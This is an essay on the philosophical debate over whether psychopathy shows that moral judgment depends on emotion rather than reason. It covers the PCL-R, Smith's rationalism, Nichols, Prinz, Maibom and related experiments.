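# Psychopathy as a test of whether morality rests on reason

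## What psychopathy is and what moral rationalism claims

Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive and antisocial conduct. Philosophers discuss it because psychopaths seem intelligent, free of delusions and well informed about moral rules, yet do not care about them. Moral rationalists hold that moral judgment, or the authority of morality, comes from reason. If someone can reason well and still fail morally, rationalists may be wrong about the source of morality, and the rival view, which traces moral judgment to emotion, gains support. A sizeable literature on this test has developed since the early 2000s. Its contributors disagree about what psychopaths are like and about which of several rationalist claims is being tested.

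### From Cleckley to the checklist

Physicians described such people long before anyone could measure psychopathy. In 1786, as Sackris recounts in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, the American physician Benjamin Rush wrote about a man named Servin, a prodigy in science and art who had no appreciation of laws or moral norms. The modern description comes from Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist at a state hospital in Georgia, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* appeared in 1941. About an eighth of the patients Cleckley saw there fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. They passed mental examinations and talked pleasantly, but they could not lead normal lives. One of them, a veteran and boxer called Max, modelled religious figures out of chewed bread and gave them to the staff. He used this talent to get permission to buy paints, then a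 private room for a studio, then parole. Soon after his release, he got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

Cleckley described one such patient as having no interest in human tragedy or joy, in life or in books. Good and evil did not move him, and he could not see that they moved other people. "It is as though he were colorblind, despite his sharp intelligence," Cleckley wrote, and nobody could explain to him what he was missing, because he had experienced nothing comparable. As Sackris explains, a colour-blind person judges distances and tells light from dark as well as anyone else, and has trouble only when a task depends on hue. Similarly, a psychopath might use the word "wrong" in most of the right places, much as a colour-blind driver learns that the top light means stop.

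Later writers often shorten this to "moral colour-blindness", but Cleckley's list of what the patient missed also included beauty, love, horror and humour. The difference matters because a person who is blind to every kind of value may also be a poor judge of his own good, and rationalists would count that as a failure of reason. Cleckley himself attributed the problem to missing emotion. He called it semantic aphasia because the patient can use the words but, lacking feeling, does not grasp their meaning.

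Cleckley proposed 16 criteria for diagnosing psychopathy. Some of these, according to the online psychology textbook Noba, were signs of apparent health, such as charm, intelligence and an absence of nervousness. The psychologist Robert Hare, who worked with prisoners, turned Cleckley's description into a scored instrument. Most researchers now use its revised version, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater scores each of its 20 items from an interview and records. In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, for example, researchers reviewed institutional files and interviewed each prisoner about his history and his dealings with other people.

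An item gets 0 if the trait is absent, 1 if it is possibly or partly present and 2 if it is definitely present, so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual research cut-off is 30, although Scandinavian studies have used 25, according to *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders*. In the cohort of young violent offenders described in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 4.2% were psychopaths at a cut-off of 30 and 15.2% at 25. Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that the average person scores about 4 and that psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the population, the vast majority of them men.

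Researchers commonly divide most of the items into two groups. Factor 1 has eight items, worth up to 16 points, that cover interpersonal and emotional traits: superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 has ten items, worth up to 20 points, that cover impulsive and antisocial traits, including proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, a lack of realistic long-term goals, poor control of behaviour and juvenile delinquency. The other two items belong to neither factor.

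On the PCL-R, a person with the maximum score on Factor 1 has 16 points, and the two unassigned items can add at most 4. Charm and callousness alone therefore cannot bring anyone to the cut-off of 30, because at least 10 points must come from Factor 2. The cool, self-controlled egoist philosophers often imagine would fall below the cut-off, and the people above it are impulsive, irresponsible or antisocial to a considerable degree. But no single trait is required, since fifteen items at 2 points each make 30. A person can score 0 on lack of empathy, or on impulsivity, and still count as a psychopath.

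Psychopathy is a matter of degree. The American Psychiatric Association's manual has the broader diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder instead of psychopathy, and researchers disagree about whether the PCL-R picks out a single condition. Philosophers are interested in the combination of traits that Wonderly describes. Psychopaths typically score average or above on intelligence tests, they have no delusions or compulsions, and many reason well enough to manipulate other people. Unlike the psychopaths of popular cinema, they are not sadists who do evil for its own sake.

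### Three rationalist claims

Discussions of what rationalists believe usually start with Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The philosopher Zarpentine sets out two of Smith's claims, one about concepts and one about what reason in fact requires. The more recent debate is mostly about a third claim, which concerns psychology.

1. The conceptual claim: it is part of the concept of a moral requirement that it is a requirement of reason. Anyone who understands the thought "I must not hurt him" thereby takes there to be a reason not to.
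2. The substantive claim: there are such requirements. Reason really does demand the things that morality is supposed to demand.
3. The psychological claim: people's moral judgments come from their rational capacities.

A person can accept the conceptual claim and reject the substantive one, just as someone who denies that ghosts exist can agree that a ghost, by definition, would be the spirit of a dead person. J. L. Mackie took roughly this view of ethics. He held that ordinary moral thought presupposes objective demands, but that there are none. Smith regards the conceptual claim as established by argument and the substantive claim as open, though he is optimistic about it.

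Smith leaves open whether there are moral requirements of reason because of his account of reasons. On that account, a person has a reason to do something in given circumstances if and only if she would want to do it in those circumstances if she were fully rational. On a standard Smith adapts from Bernard Williams, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that correct deliberation includes asking whether one's desires fit together under general principles, and gaining or losing desires as a result. There are moral requirements of reason only if all fully rational agents, wherever they start, would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, and nobody has shown that they would.

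The psychological claim is about how people actually reach moral verdicts. May (2018) defends it in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, defining reasoning as inference from some beliefs to others. Such inference can be fast and unconscious, as when an employee gathers from a subtle change in her boss's manner that she is about to lose her job. An instant moral verdict may therefore still be a product of reason. The collection containing May's essay, *The many moral rationalisms* (2018), adds the thesis that people can know moral requirements a priori, without relying on observation, but psychopathy has little bearing on that thesis.

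Sentimentalism is the view that emotions are part of moral judgment or are needed to produce it. It competes most directly with the psychological claim. May points out that the line between the two views isn't sharp, because emotions involve appraisals of a situation as well as feelings, and because everybody allows emotion some role. A rationalist can say that emotion draws attention to a victim's suffering, or that anger follows the verdict that someone has done wrong. To really disagree with the rationalist, a sentimentalist has to say that feelings do more in moral judgment than assist reasoning.

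### Judgment and motivation

A separate dispute concerns the link between moral judgment and motivation. Suppose Anna judges that it is right for her to visit a friend in hospital but has no desire to go. On Smith's analysis, she believes that she would want to go if she were fully rational, so by her own judgment she falls short of full rationality. Smith generalises this into the practicality requirement, which says that anyone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This irrationality includes weakness of will, and presumably also exhaustion, apathy and despair, which the philosopher Michael Stocker listed in 1979 as states that stop people being motivated by what they value.

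Motivational internalism is the stronger view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, not to do it. Externalists deny this, and their favourite example is the amoralist, who makes genuine moral judgments but is not moved by them at all. A single amoralist, rational or not, would refute this form of internalism. The practicality requirement is harder to refute because it allows for amoralists whose practical reason is impaired, so only a rational amoralist would be a counterexample.

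When someone cites a psychopath as a real-life amoralist, the standard internalist reply is that he makes only "inverted-commas" judgments, in which "wrong" means only "what other people call wrong". If the only support for this reply is that he is unmoved, it assumes the disputed link between moral judgment and motivation. Wonderly observes that much of the debate depends on whether the two sides can agree on a criterion for moral judgment that presupposes neither the presence nor the absence of motivation.

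### The moral/conventional task

The best-known candidate for such a mark is a test from developmental psychology, associated with Elliot Turiel. An experimenter describes transgressions, some of which harm somebody and some of which only break a local rule. In Sackris's classroom examples, the moral transgression is one pupil hitting another, and the conventional one is a pupil speaking without raising a hand.

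For each transgression, the experimenter asks whether the act was permissible, how serious it was, and sometimes why it was wrong. The most important question is whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. A person draws the moral/conventional distinction, rather than treating both acts alike, if she judges hitting to be more serious and wrong whatever the teacher permits, and explains this by the harm to the victim. She must also judge speaking without raising a hand to be wrong only because there is a rule against it.

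The task appeals to both sides because none of its questions are about what the subject feels or would do. Researchers can therefore seemingly use it to test whether someone understands what is special about moral rules without first settling whether he cares about them. But this works only if independence from authority is what sets moral rules apart.

### The argument from psychopathy

With these terms in hand, the test that psychopaths are supposed to provide comes to this:

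1. Psychopaths fail morally.
2. Their reason is intact.
3. Their emotions are impaired.
4. So morality depends on emotion.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a sentimentalist, has called psychopathy "the perfect test case" for the thesis that moral development needs emotions. The reasoning resembles that of a neurologist who finds that a patient has lost one ability but kept another, infers that the lost ability does not consist in the remaining one, and looks for what else is damaged. This inference is not a proof, because the premises could all be true and the moral failure could still have some third cause. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that impaired emotion explains the failure better than anything else does.

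The first premise is also ambiguous. "Fail morally" might mean that psychopaths behave badly (which nobody doubts), that they cannot make proper moral judgments, or that they make such judgments but are not moved by them. Bad behaviour alone is not evidence about where moral judgment comes from, so sentimentalists such as Prinz rely on the claim that psychopaths cannot make proper moral judgments.

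Sackris denies that they have shown it, arguing that after more than two decades of experiments, the evidence for a moral incapacity is mixed at best. Sackris also argues that people seem to judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for everything else, so psychopathy has no separate moral faculty to disable. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a general capacity can still fail in one domain if it lacks the information that domain requires. For example, a colour-blind person with excellent judgment can still fail to sort red apples from green ones.

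Most rationalists have concentrated on the second premise. Intelligence tests measure something other than practical reason, which is the capacity to set ends, weigh considerations and act on the result. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain their moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. *On Rational Amoralists*, by contrast, defends the premise on the ground that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. Few people reject the third premise outright, although how deep the emotional impairment goes is far from settled.

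One can also grant all three premises and resist the conclusion. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, draws on the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues to argue that people need affect to respond to norms of reason. On that view, damaged emotion and damaged responsiveness to reasons are not competing explanations. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, likewise concludes that rationalist accounts are compatible with the evidence. May objects instead that psychopathy is a developmental disorder, so at most it could show that people need certain emotions to acquire moral concepts. It would not follow that they still need those emotions once they have the concepts, just as a child may need training wheels to learn to ride a bicycle but not to ride one later.

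If the argument is sound, though, it counts fairly directly against the psychological claim, provided that "depends" covers the mature judgments of adults and not only their upbringing. It bears much less directly on the other two claims.

The four steps don't address what people mean by "wrong", so they can challenge the conceptual claim only through the practicality requirement, which Smith derives from that claim. A rational person who sincerely judged an act wrong but had no motivation to avoid it would refute both the requirement and the claim. But a psychopath can be such a counterexample only if his moral judgments are genuine, and a sentimentalist who takes the first premise to mean that psychopaths fail to make genuine moral judgments has already denied this. Even genuine judgments would not be enough, as Reichlin points out in *The Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism*.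 If psychopathy disrupts practical reason, then a psychopath who is unmoved by his moral judgments is consistent with the practicality requirement.

Zarpentine targets the substantive claim because Smith's account requires fully rational agents to converge in what they want. People who cannot add do not refute arithmetic, but if some psychopaths are fully rational and still do not come to want what everyone else would want, then fully rational agents do not converge, and on Smith's own account there are no moral requirements of reason. Anyone who still held the conceptual claim would have to accept that there are no true moral requirements, and Zarpentine thinks it better to give up the supposed tie between the concept of morality and reason than to give up morality. Smith could reply that the psychopath's desires are not systematically justified. Zarpentine answers that Smith cannot build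 the right moral beliefs into the definition of full rationality, because that would assume what he has to show.

The answer is fair as far as it goes. The weak point comes earlier, in the move from "psychopaths' moral deficiency is not due to a rational defect" to "some psychopaths may be fully rational". Full rationality in Smith's sense means having no false beliefs and every relevant true one, and Hare's checklist for psychopathy includes a kind of false belief, an inflated opinion of oneself. An idealised psychopath, with his errors corrected and his callousness left in place, might threaten convergence, as any wholly coherent villain would. But nobody has examined such a person, and Smith and his critics disagree about whether the callousness would survive the corrections.

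## Nichols: psychopaths fail morally because they lack feeling

The philosopher Shaun Nichols gave the argument from psychopathy its best-known form, first in the article "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002) and then in the book *Sentimental Rules* (2004). He argues against the conceptual claim by appealing to what ordinary people say about psychopaths, and against the psychological claim by appealing to psychologists' findings about them. The first argument has fared badly, but the second is still central to the debate.

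### What ordinary people say about a psychopath

Smith defends the conceptual claim by starting from platitudes, things anyone who has mastered moral words would accept. The practicality requirement follows from that claim, so people who have mastered the word "wrong" should find something odd about a rational person who judges that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Yet many films and novels have such characters, and audiences seem to understand them easily.

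Nichols described a psychopath named John to 26 undergraduates with no philosophical training. *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the description. John is a criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting people and has injured and killed for money. He says he knows that hurting others is wrong, but that he just doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, 85% of the students said yes. Nichols took this to show that ordinary people have no trouble with the idea of a rational amoralist, and that the practicality requirement is therefore not part of the ordinary concept of moral judgment.

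The result did not replicate. Björnsson and colleagues gave exactly the same text to 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did. The original sample of 26 was small, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points, so the groups probably differed in who they were or in how they understood the question.

The description also doesn't specify that John is practically rational, as the philosopher Richard Joyce pointed out, and Smith's requirement applies only to people who are. (Joyce thinks rationalism is false. In *Response to Nichols and Katz*, he explains that he defends it only because he objects to rejecting a false theory on the basis of an unsound argument.) Nor does the description rule out that John is faintly reluctant to hurt people, which would be enough for most internalists. And Nichols asked about understanding,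 whereas internalism is a thesis about moral belief.

Björnsson and colleagues therefore wrote a milder and more explicit story. Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but she lacks compassion and has no impulse to take it. Most respondents said Anna understands that her choice is wrong, but fewer than half said she believes it.

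In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund described a character called Anna, who watches a programme on famine and isn't at all motivated to give. They asked 176 people, almost all of them students, whether she could think she is morally required to give. The table gives the answers to all these questions when the character is a psychopath.

| Survey | Question about the psychopath | "Yes" |
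|---|---|---|
| Nichols | Does John really understand that hurting others is wrong? | 85% of 26 |
| Björnsson and colleagues, online | The same | 48% of 93 |
| Björnsson and colleagues, college students | The same | 50% of 40 |
| Björnsson and colleagues, online | Does Anna understand that her choice is wrong? | 76% of 83 |
| Björnsson and colleagues, online | Does Anna believe it? | 46% of 79 |
| Björnsson and colleagues, online | Does Anna herself think so? | 49% of 86 |
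| Strandberg and Björklund | Could Anna think that she is required to give? | 42% of 175 |

The psychopath is a poor example for Nichols's purpose. When Strandberg and Björklund described Anna as mentally healthy and functioning normally, 79% of respondents accepted that she could think herself morally required to give and still have no motivation to do so. A healthy but indifferent person is also closer to what Smith's requirement rules out. This result still calls for some caution, because Björnsson and colleagues point out that "could it be the case" may mean only "for all we know".

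Probably no such poll could refute Smith. People often accept principles without noticing all their consequences, and someone who says that John understands might agree, on reflection, that his judgment lacks something essential. But the surveys do undermine any confident appeal, by either side, to what everybody thinks.

### Ruling out defects of reason

The second argument concerns real psychopaths. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that imprisoned psychopaths, unlike other prisoners, failed to draw the moral/conventional distinction, though later studies have mostly not confirmed this. Nichols treats the ability to draw the distinction as the core of moral judgment. He argues that if people's moral judgments come from their rational capacities, psychopaths' failure on the task should come from some defect in those capacities, but he finds no such defect.

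One candidate is perspective-taking, the ability to imagine being in another person's state of mind. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the founders of the psychology of moral development, gave it great weight. Someone who cannot imagine being the victim would seem unable to find out what is wrong with hitting.

But psychopaths can represent what others think and feel, and the manipulative ones depend on it. Blair (2005), reviewing research on empathy, found no sign that psychopaths are impaired in this ability, known as cognitive empathy. They did show clear difficulties with a specific form of emotional empathy.

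Autistic people show roughly the reverse pattern. They have trouble working out what others are thinking, but their emotional response to others is less clearly affected. In experiments, autistic children are less likely to notice that someone is upset, but once they notice, they are as likely as other children to help. They also draw the moral/conventional distinction. So psychopaths don't seem to lack perspective-taking, and people can apparently draw the distinction without much of it.

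Poor general reasoning is another possible explanation for psychopaths' failure on Blair's test, but a less promising one. Psychopaths typically have normal intelligence, and the prisoners who passed the test were not noticeably more intelligent than those who failed. Preschool children also pass, although they reason badly about most things, so the test can't require much logic.

Smith himself suggests another explanation, intellectual arrogance, which Zarpentine discusses. A man who insists that fully rational people would not object to robbery, when nearly everybody disagrees and he has no special evidence, gives his own opinion too much weight. This fits the grandiosity on Hare's checklist. But arrogance explains at most why someone would hold on to an eccentric view of what he has reason to do. It doesn't explain why he would fail to see a difference between hitting a classmate and talking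 out of turn, which plenty of arrogant people do see.

Since none of these defects explains the failure, and psychopaths show weak bodily responses to other people's distress, Nichols concludes that the failure is emotional.

Nichols's two arguments are consistent, though they may seem to conflict. The survey argument depends on ordinary people saying that John understands morality, while the psychological argument depends on real psychopaths not understanding it properly. Both can be true because people can coherently imagine a psychopath who understands morality even if none exists.

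### Rules with feeling

Blair had already suggested how the emotional defect could produce the moral one. In some social species, an animal that is winning a fight stops when its opponent makes a gesture of submission. Blair proposed that humans have something similar, a violence inhibition mechanism, which other people's distress triggers.

When a small girl snatches a toy from another child and the other child cries, the crying gives her an unpleasant jolt and makes her draw back. After enough episodes like this, the mere thought of snatching brings on the same feeling, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food. Talking out of turn seldom makes anyone cry, so the thought of it stays neutral. A child in whom this mechanism is faulty misses this training. Adults may tell her that both acts are forbidden, but nothing in her own experience marks one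 as different in kind from the other.

In later work, Blair gives this role to negative emotions more generally. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, objects to this broader version. Larsen doubts that anyone could lack negative emotions while keeping positive ones, and adds that negative emotions also support a good deal of wrongdoing, as when a pupil joins in bullying for fear of becoming the next victim. The bullying example does not count against the original proposal, because the violence inhibition mechanism responds to the victim's distress, not to fear for oneself.

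Nichols accepts that emotional responses to others' distress matter but denies that they are enough for moral judgment. A child who falls off a swing and howls upsets the people around her as much as if someone had pushed her, yet they think the fall is bad, not wrong. If moral judgment were only a learned aversion to things that go with distress, people could not tell misfortune from wrongdoing.

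In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols therefore argues that moral judgment needs a second component, a body of rules about which actions are forbidden. Children learn these rules from the people around them. Rules alone are not enough, since children also learn rules that aren't moral, such as how to use cutlery. On his account, people treat prohibitions on harm as serious and independent of anyone's permission because the forbidden actions already tend to upset them. Royzman (2011), who tested the theory, describes it as a convergence between strong negative feeling about an action and a socially acquired belief that the action is wrong.

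If the special standing comes from a rule together with an emotion, as this theory holds, then other emotions should also be able to confer it, even on rules that protect nobody. Blair's theory does not predict this. Nichols tested the prediction with disgust. In one of his stories, a dinner guest snorts, spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. People judged this more serious than an emotionally neutral breach of manners, and they tended to think it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Those who were less easily disgusted were more likely to think the host's permission would make it acceptable. In a review of *Sentimental Rules*, Levy notes that the book draws on such research with both children and adults.

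The disgust results are better evidence for Nichols than anything he takes from psychopathy, because the emotion varies among people who lack most of psychopaths' other peculiarities. But the results also create a difficulty for him, because if the task counts spitting in one's own glass as "moral", it may be measuring how strongly people feel about a rule rather than whether they grasp what is moral about it.

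According to Nichols's theory, psychopaths can recite moral rules because they have learned them, but they lack the feeling that normally accompanies those rules, so a rule against assault has about the same standing for them as a rule about cutlery.

Nichols can accept that people make some moral judgments without emotion. Emotion may matter mainly during development, when a child's reactions to suffering give the rules against harm a special status that lasts into adulthood. An exhausted nurse who feels nothing at the end of a shift still thinks it would be wrong to hit a patient, even if the hospital allowed it. But this developmental version leaves Nichols with much less to dispute with May, who can accept that emotion plays the same role in childhood.

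Nichols also argues against the objectivity of morality, and an essay from the think tank IEET sets out his argument. It considers intelligent, well-informed Martians who do not share human emotions and see nothing wrong with torturing puppies. If emotion gives the rules against harm their standing, purely rational creatures without it would not arrive at the same rules. There is also no independent ground for calling human emotions correct and Martian ones mistaken, so the Martians have made no intellectual error, however appalling they are.

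This bears on the substantive claim because it implies that not all fully rational agents would converge. The Martian is a clearer example than the psychopath, but only because Nichols stipulates that the Martians are rational. The IEET essay places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that every rational creature must have such feelings, and finds no argument for that view that isn't circular. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that no such argument is possible.

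### Stronger and weaker versions

On Nichols's theory, a person can grasp a rule against killing without any feeling, and feeling then gives the rule its special standing. Prinz thinks emotions are part of moral concepts themselves. For him, believing that murder is wrong means having what he calls a sentiment, a lasting disposition to feel disapproval of murder. Someone with this sentiment need not feel disapproval every time they think about murder. But if a man says murder is wrong, then witnesses one and feels no disapproval, Prinz's view implies that he did not really believe it.

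Larsen retells the thought experiment Prinz uses to support this view. Mary grows up alone, without any moral feelings. She then shuts herself in her study with the great moral philosophers and learns about maximising pleasure and acting on universal principles. She can now say what each theory forbids. According to Prinz, she has no moral standpoint of her own until the thought of killing someone for no reason disturbs her.

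Prinz also cites "moral dumbfounding", a term from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who asked people about a person who cooks and eats discarded human flesh that someone had donated for research. Most said this was wrong but could not give a compelling reason, and some admitted that they simply knew it was wrong. Prinz infers that an emotion can suffice for a moral judgment. But people often can't report how they reached a conclusion, and May counts fast, unconscious inference as reasoning too. As for Mary, a rationalist can answer that she will have a moral standpoint as soon as she accepts one of the theories in her books, and readers who aren't already sentimentalists may not share Prinz's verdict.

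Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, says that psychopaths' emotional deficits result in moral blindness. He means that psychopaths form no moral judgments, not merely that they give the wrong standing to rules they have learned. His view is easier to test than Nichols's because it should apply to people who lose their emotions late in life. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, who have varying deficits in their ability to feel certain emotions. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that these patients still make genuine moral judgments but have lost the motivation that usually goes with them. If she is right, this is evidence against Prinz's view but not against the developmental version of Nichols's theory, because patients injured as adults had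 already been through a normal moral education. Prinz could reply that their emotional deficits are only partial, so they still have enough feeling to sustain their moral beliefs.

Larsen thinks that Prinz and Blair both overstate what psychopaths lack. People who cannot process emotion lose motivation of every kind and come close to paralysis, which plainly does not happen to psychopaths. At least some psychopaths seem to feel all the usual emotions, but less intensely. Larsen compares them to people with poor eyesight, who see everything less sharply, rather than to Cleckley's colour-blind man, who misses one aspect of things altogether.

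This changes what a sentimentalist should predict. A moral judgment has a direction, for or against, and a strength. Larsen supposes, for the sake of argument, that the direction depends on whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant and the strength on how aroused the person is. On that assumption, someone whose feelings are uniformly faint would still disapprove of murder, and more than of theft. He would also draw the moral/conventional distinction, since an assault would bother him more than chatter in a classroom, and in a different way. But he would disapprove of everything less strongly than other people do. So a sentimentalist should expect psychopaths to give the usual answers to questions about right and wrong.

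Larsen's proposal is hard to test because a psychopath whose disapproval is weaker across the board may still rank offences exactly as other people do and use the same words for them. Larsen suggests looking for a threshold instead. Most people think some wrongs should be legal, such as a humiliating prank with ink in a shampoo bottle. If an act has to arouse a certain amount of feeling before people want to forbid it, psychopaths should want to forbid fewer things. But Larsen calls the idea of such a threshold speculative, and the test would also require participants whose emotions are all weak, which a high score on the PCL-R does not guarantee.

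The proposal also creates a problem for sentimentalists. Prinz called psychopathy the perfect test case because he expected psychopaths to fail where other people succeed. If sentimentalists now expect psychopaths to succeed, they predict the same thing as a rationalist who thinks psychopaths reason well enough to make moral judgments, so psychopaths' answers to simple moral questions can't favour either side. Only differences of degree could, and even those would be ambiguous, because a rationalist can accept that emotion makes a wrong seem worse once reason has identified it as wrong.

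### Whether feeling is necessary or only helps

Even if psychopaths both respond weakly to suffering and judge moral questions badly, Nichols's argument works only if the weak response explains the bad judgment. The bad judgment could instead explain the lack of feeling. People often feel guilty because they judge that they have done wrong, so someone who seldom makes such judgments will seldom feel guilt. Blair has a good answer to this. The sight of a crying face can change a person's heart rate or sweating before any question of right and wrong comes up, so poor moral judgment probably doesn't cause a weak reaction of that kind.

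It is harder to rule out that something else causes both deficits. Kennett, for instance, replies to Nichols that psychopaths lack concern for reasons in general.

Even if the weak response does cause the poor judgment, someone without a normal response might still be able to judge well. Deaf children who grow up without sign language often have severe difficulties with language, but those who learn to sign from infancy acquire it normally. Someone who had studied only the first group might wrongly conclude that language depends on hearing, which is just the usual way to acquire it. Similarly, distress at other people's suffering may be how children usually learn what is special about harm, but a child without it could still learn this from explanation and argument. Prinz's own wording allows for this. On what he calls the prevailing interpretation, psychopaths lack the emotions on which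 moral judgments "ordinarily depend", which need not mean that moral judgments always depend on them.

Nichols has good evidence that drawing the moral/conventional distinction doesn't require much perspective-taking, because autistic children have difficulty with perspective-taking and still draw the distinction. Comparing averages couldn't provide equally good evidence that emotion is required. Researchers would have to look at the individuals who respond least to other people's distress. If that response is necessary, all of them should fail to draw the distinction, however intelligent they are and however carefully their parents explained things to them, but if it only helps, some should succeed.

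Psychopaths who pass the task would seem to refute Nichols only if they lack the relevant emotions. If Larsen is right that their emotions are merely faint, their success doesn't show that people can make moral judgments without feeling. Sentimentalists could also no longer cite psychopaths as people who cannot make moral judgments because they lack feeling.

The case for an emotional explanation also depends on how thoroughly Nichols has looked for a defect in psychopaths' reasoning. He has good grounds for setting aside perspective-taking and general intelligence as explanations. But neither is practical reason, and the impulsive traits in Factor 2 are some reason to suspect that psychopaths' practical reason is defective.

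## Maibom: psychopaths reason badly about what to do

Maibom argues that psychopaths' practical reason is defective. To defend rationalism, she only has to show that there is a serious competing explanation for their immorality, not that missing emotion plays no part in it.

### How a goal crowds out other considerations

Hare describes a psychopath who stopped for beer on his way to a party and found that he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant and putting his own freedom at risk. Wonderly cites the case as an example of behaviour that harms the psychopath as well as the victim.

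Maibom's explanation starts with attention. People pursuing a goal normally attend to other things too, such as whether the plan is still working and what its downsides are. She thinks psychopaths become fixed on the goal and have difficulty keeping the rest in mind. They may overlook another person's welfare, a moral or legal rule, or a fact about their own interests, such as the likelihood of arrest. A single defect would make them both imprudent and immoral, which fits the man with the piece of wood better than the picture of a cool egoist does.

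Maibom calls this a failure of reason by a standard of practical rationality she takes from the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill. Someone who wills an end must also will the indispensable means that are in his power. He must choose some means sufficient for the end, and create them if none exist. His specific intentions must be consistent with one another, and the foreseeable consequences of acting on them must fit his underlying purpose. The robber seems to violate this last requirement, at least if he wanted to enjoy the party and stay out of prison. Maibom also mentions psychopaths' inflated view of their abilities, which would lead them to misjudge such consequences.

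The same requirements are supposed to connect planning with morality. In Kant's test, a person considers whether he could will that everyone act on his plan. Suppose a man plans to borrow money on a promise he won't keep. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises and his plan would fail, so he can't consistently will both the plan and the general rule. To see this, he has to think about his goal, his means, what other people would do and what would follow. In *Moral Understanding in the Psychopath*, Malatesti restates Maibom's reasoning that universalising a plan takes consistency in conceiving and willing it, and that a person lacks this consistency if he doesn't see that adopting an end commits him either to the means or to giving up the end.

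The step from consistency to morality is the weakest part of the argument. John Deigh, another rationalist whom Malatesti discusses, pointed out in 1995 that someone might see that other people care about their interests, assume that only his own matter, and universalise his plans without inconsistency. Deigh therefore also requires mature empathy, which includes treating other people's interests as reasons. But once a rationalist adds this requirement, inattention can't fully explain psychopaths' moral failure, because a perfectly attentive egoist would fail too.

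### Experiments on reward and punishment

Maibom supports her claim about practical reason with a long series of learning experiments. In 1957, the psychologist David Lykken built a "mental maze" with 20 decision points, each with four levers. One lever moved the participant to the next point. The other three did not, and one of them also gave him an electric shock. Since all three wrong levers were equally useless for getting through the maze, learning to avoid the shock was incidental to the task. Psychologists call this kind of learning passive avoidance. Over repeated attempts, psychopaths kept pressing the punished levers more than other participants did.

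In 1987, Joseph Newman and his colleagues published a study that used a card game. The participant starts with 10 chips, each worth money, and can play as many cards as he likes from a pack of 100. A face card wins him a chip and a number card loses him one. The chance of losing starts low and rises by ten percentage points after every ten cards, until the last ten cards all lose. On these odds, a player is 20 chips up after 40 cards and breaks even over the next ten. If he continues, he is back to his original 10 chips after 90 cards and has none after 100. Psychopaths played longer than other participants, and children with psychopathic tendencies had similar trouble stopping.

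Psychopaths also have trouble adapting when the rewarded choice changes. In a task Derek Mitchell and colleagues used in 2002, participants choose between two shapes on a screen and learn from the words "correct" and "incorrect" which one to pick. At three of the nine stages, the right answer becomes the wrong one. Psychopaths did worse than other prisoners at these reversals, but no worse when they had to shift attention to a different feature of the stimuli. This counts slightly against the view that their basic problem is attention.

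The Iowa gambling task tests whether people learn to give up large immediate gains that lead to larger losses later. Participants make 100 choices from four decks of cards. Ten cards from either of the first two decks win $1,000 in play money but lose $1,250, while ten from either of the other two win $500 but lose $250. Someone who always chose from the first pair would end up $2,500 down, and someone who always chose from the second would end up $2,500 ahead. Psychopaths chose badly throughout the task and lost heavily.

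Newman explains such results with the response modulation hypothesis. He argues that once psychopaths have settled into a way of responding, they have difficulty shifting attention from their main focus to secondary information that should make them change course. Researchers also call this an attention bottleneck. The best evidence for it is that small changes to a task can make psychopaths perform like everyone else. The table lists some of these changes, which *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2016) collects from several research groups.

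| Task | How psychopaths differ | When the difference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Passive avoidance | They make more responses that bring punishment | Participants only have to avoid punishment and have no reward to pursue |
| Card game | They play on for longer | Participants can see their net earnings and must pause before choosing |
| Reversal | They make more errors and adapt more slowly | Participants don't know that there is anything to learn |
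| Responding to a letter surrounded by distracting letters | The distracting letters interfere less | A cue highlights the position of the distracting letters too |

The last row describes a task on which psychopaths do better than other people. When a cue shows them where the important letter will appear, the letters around it distract them less. This is hard to explain as general incompetence and is what one would expect from unusually narrow attention.

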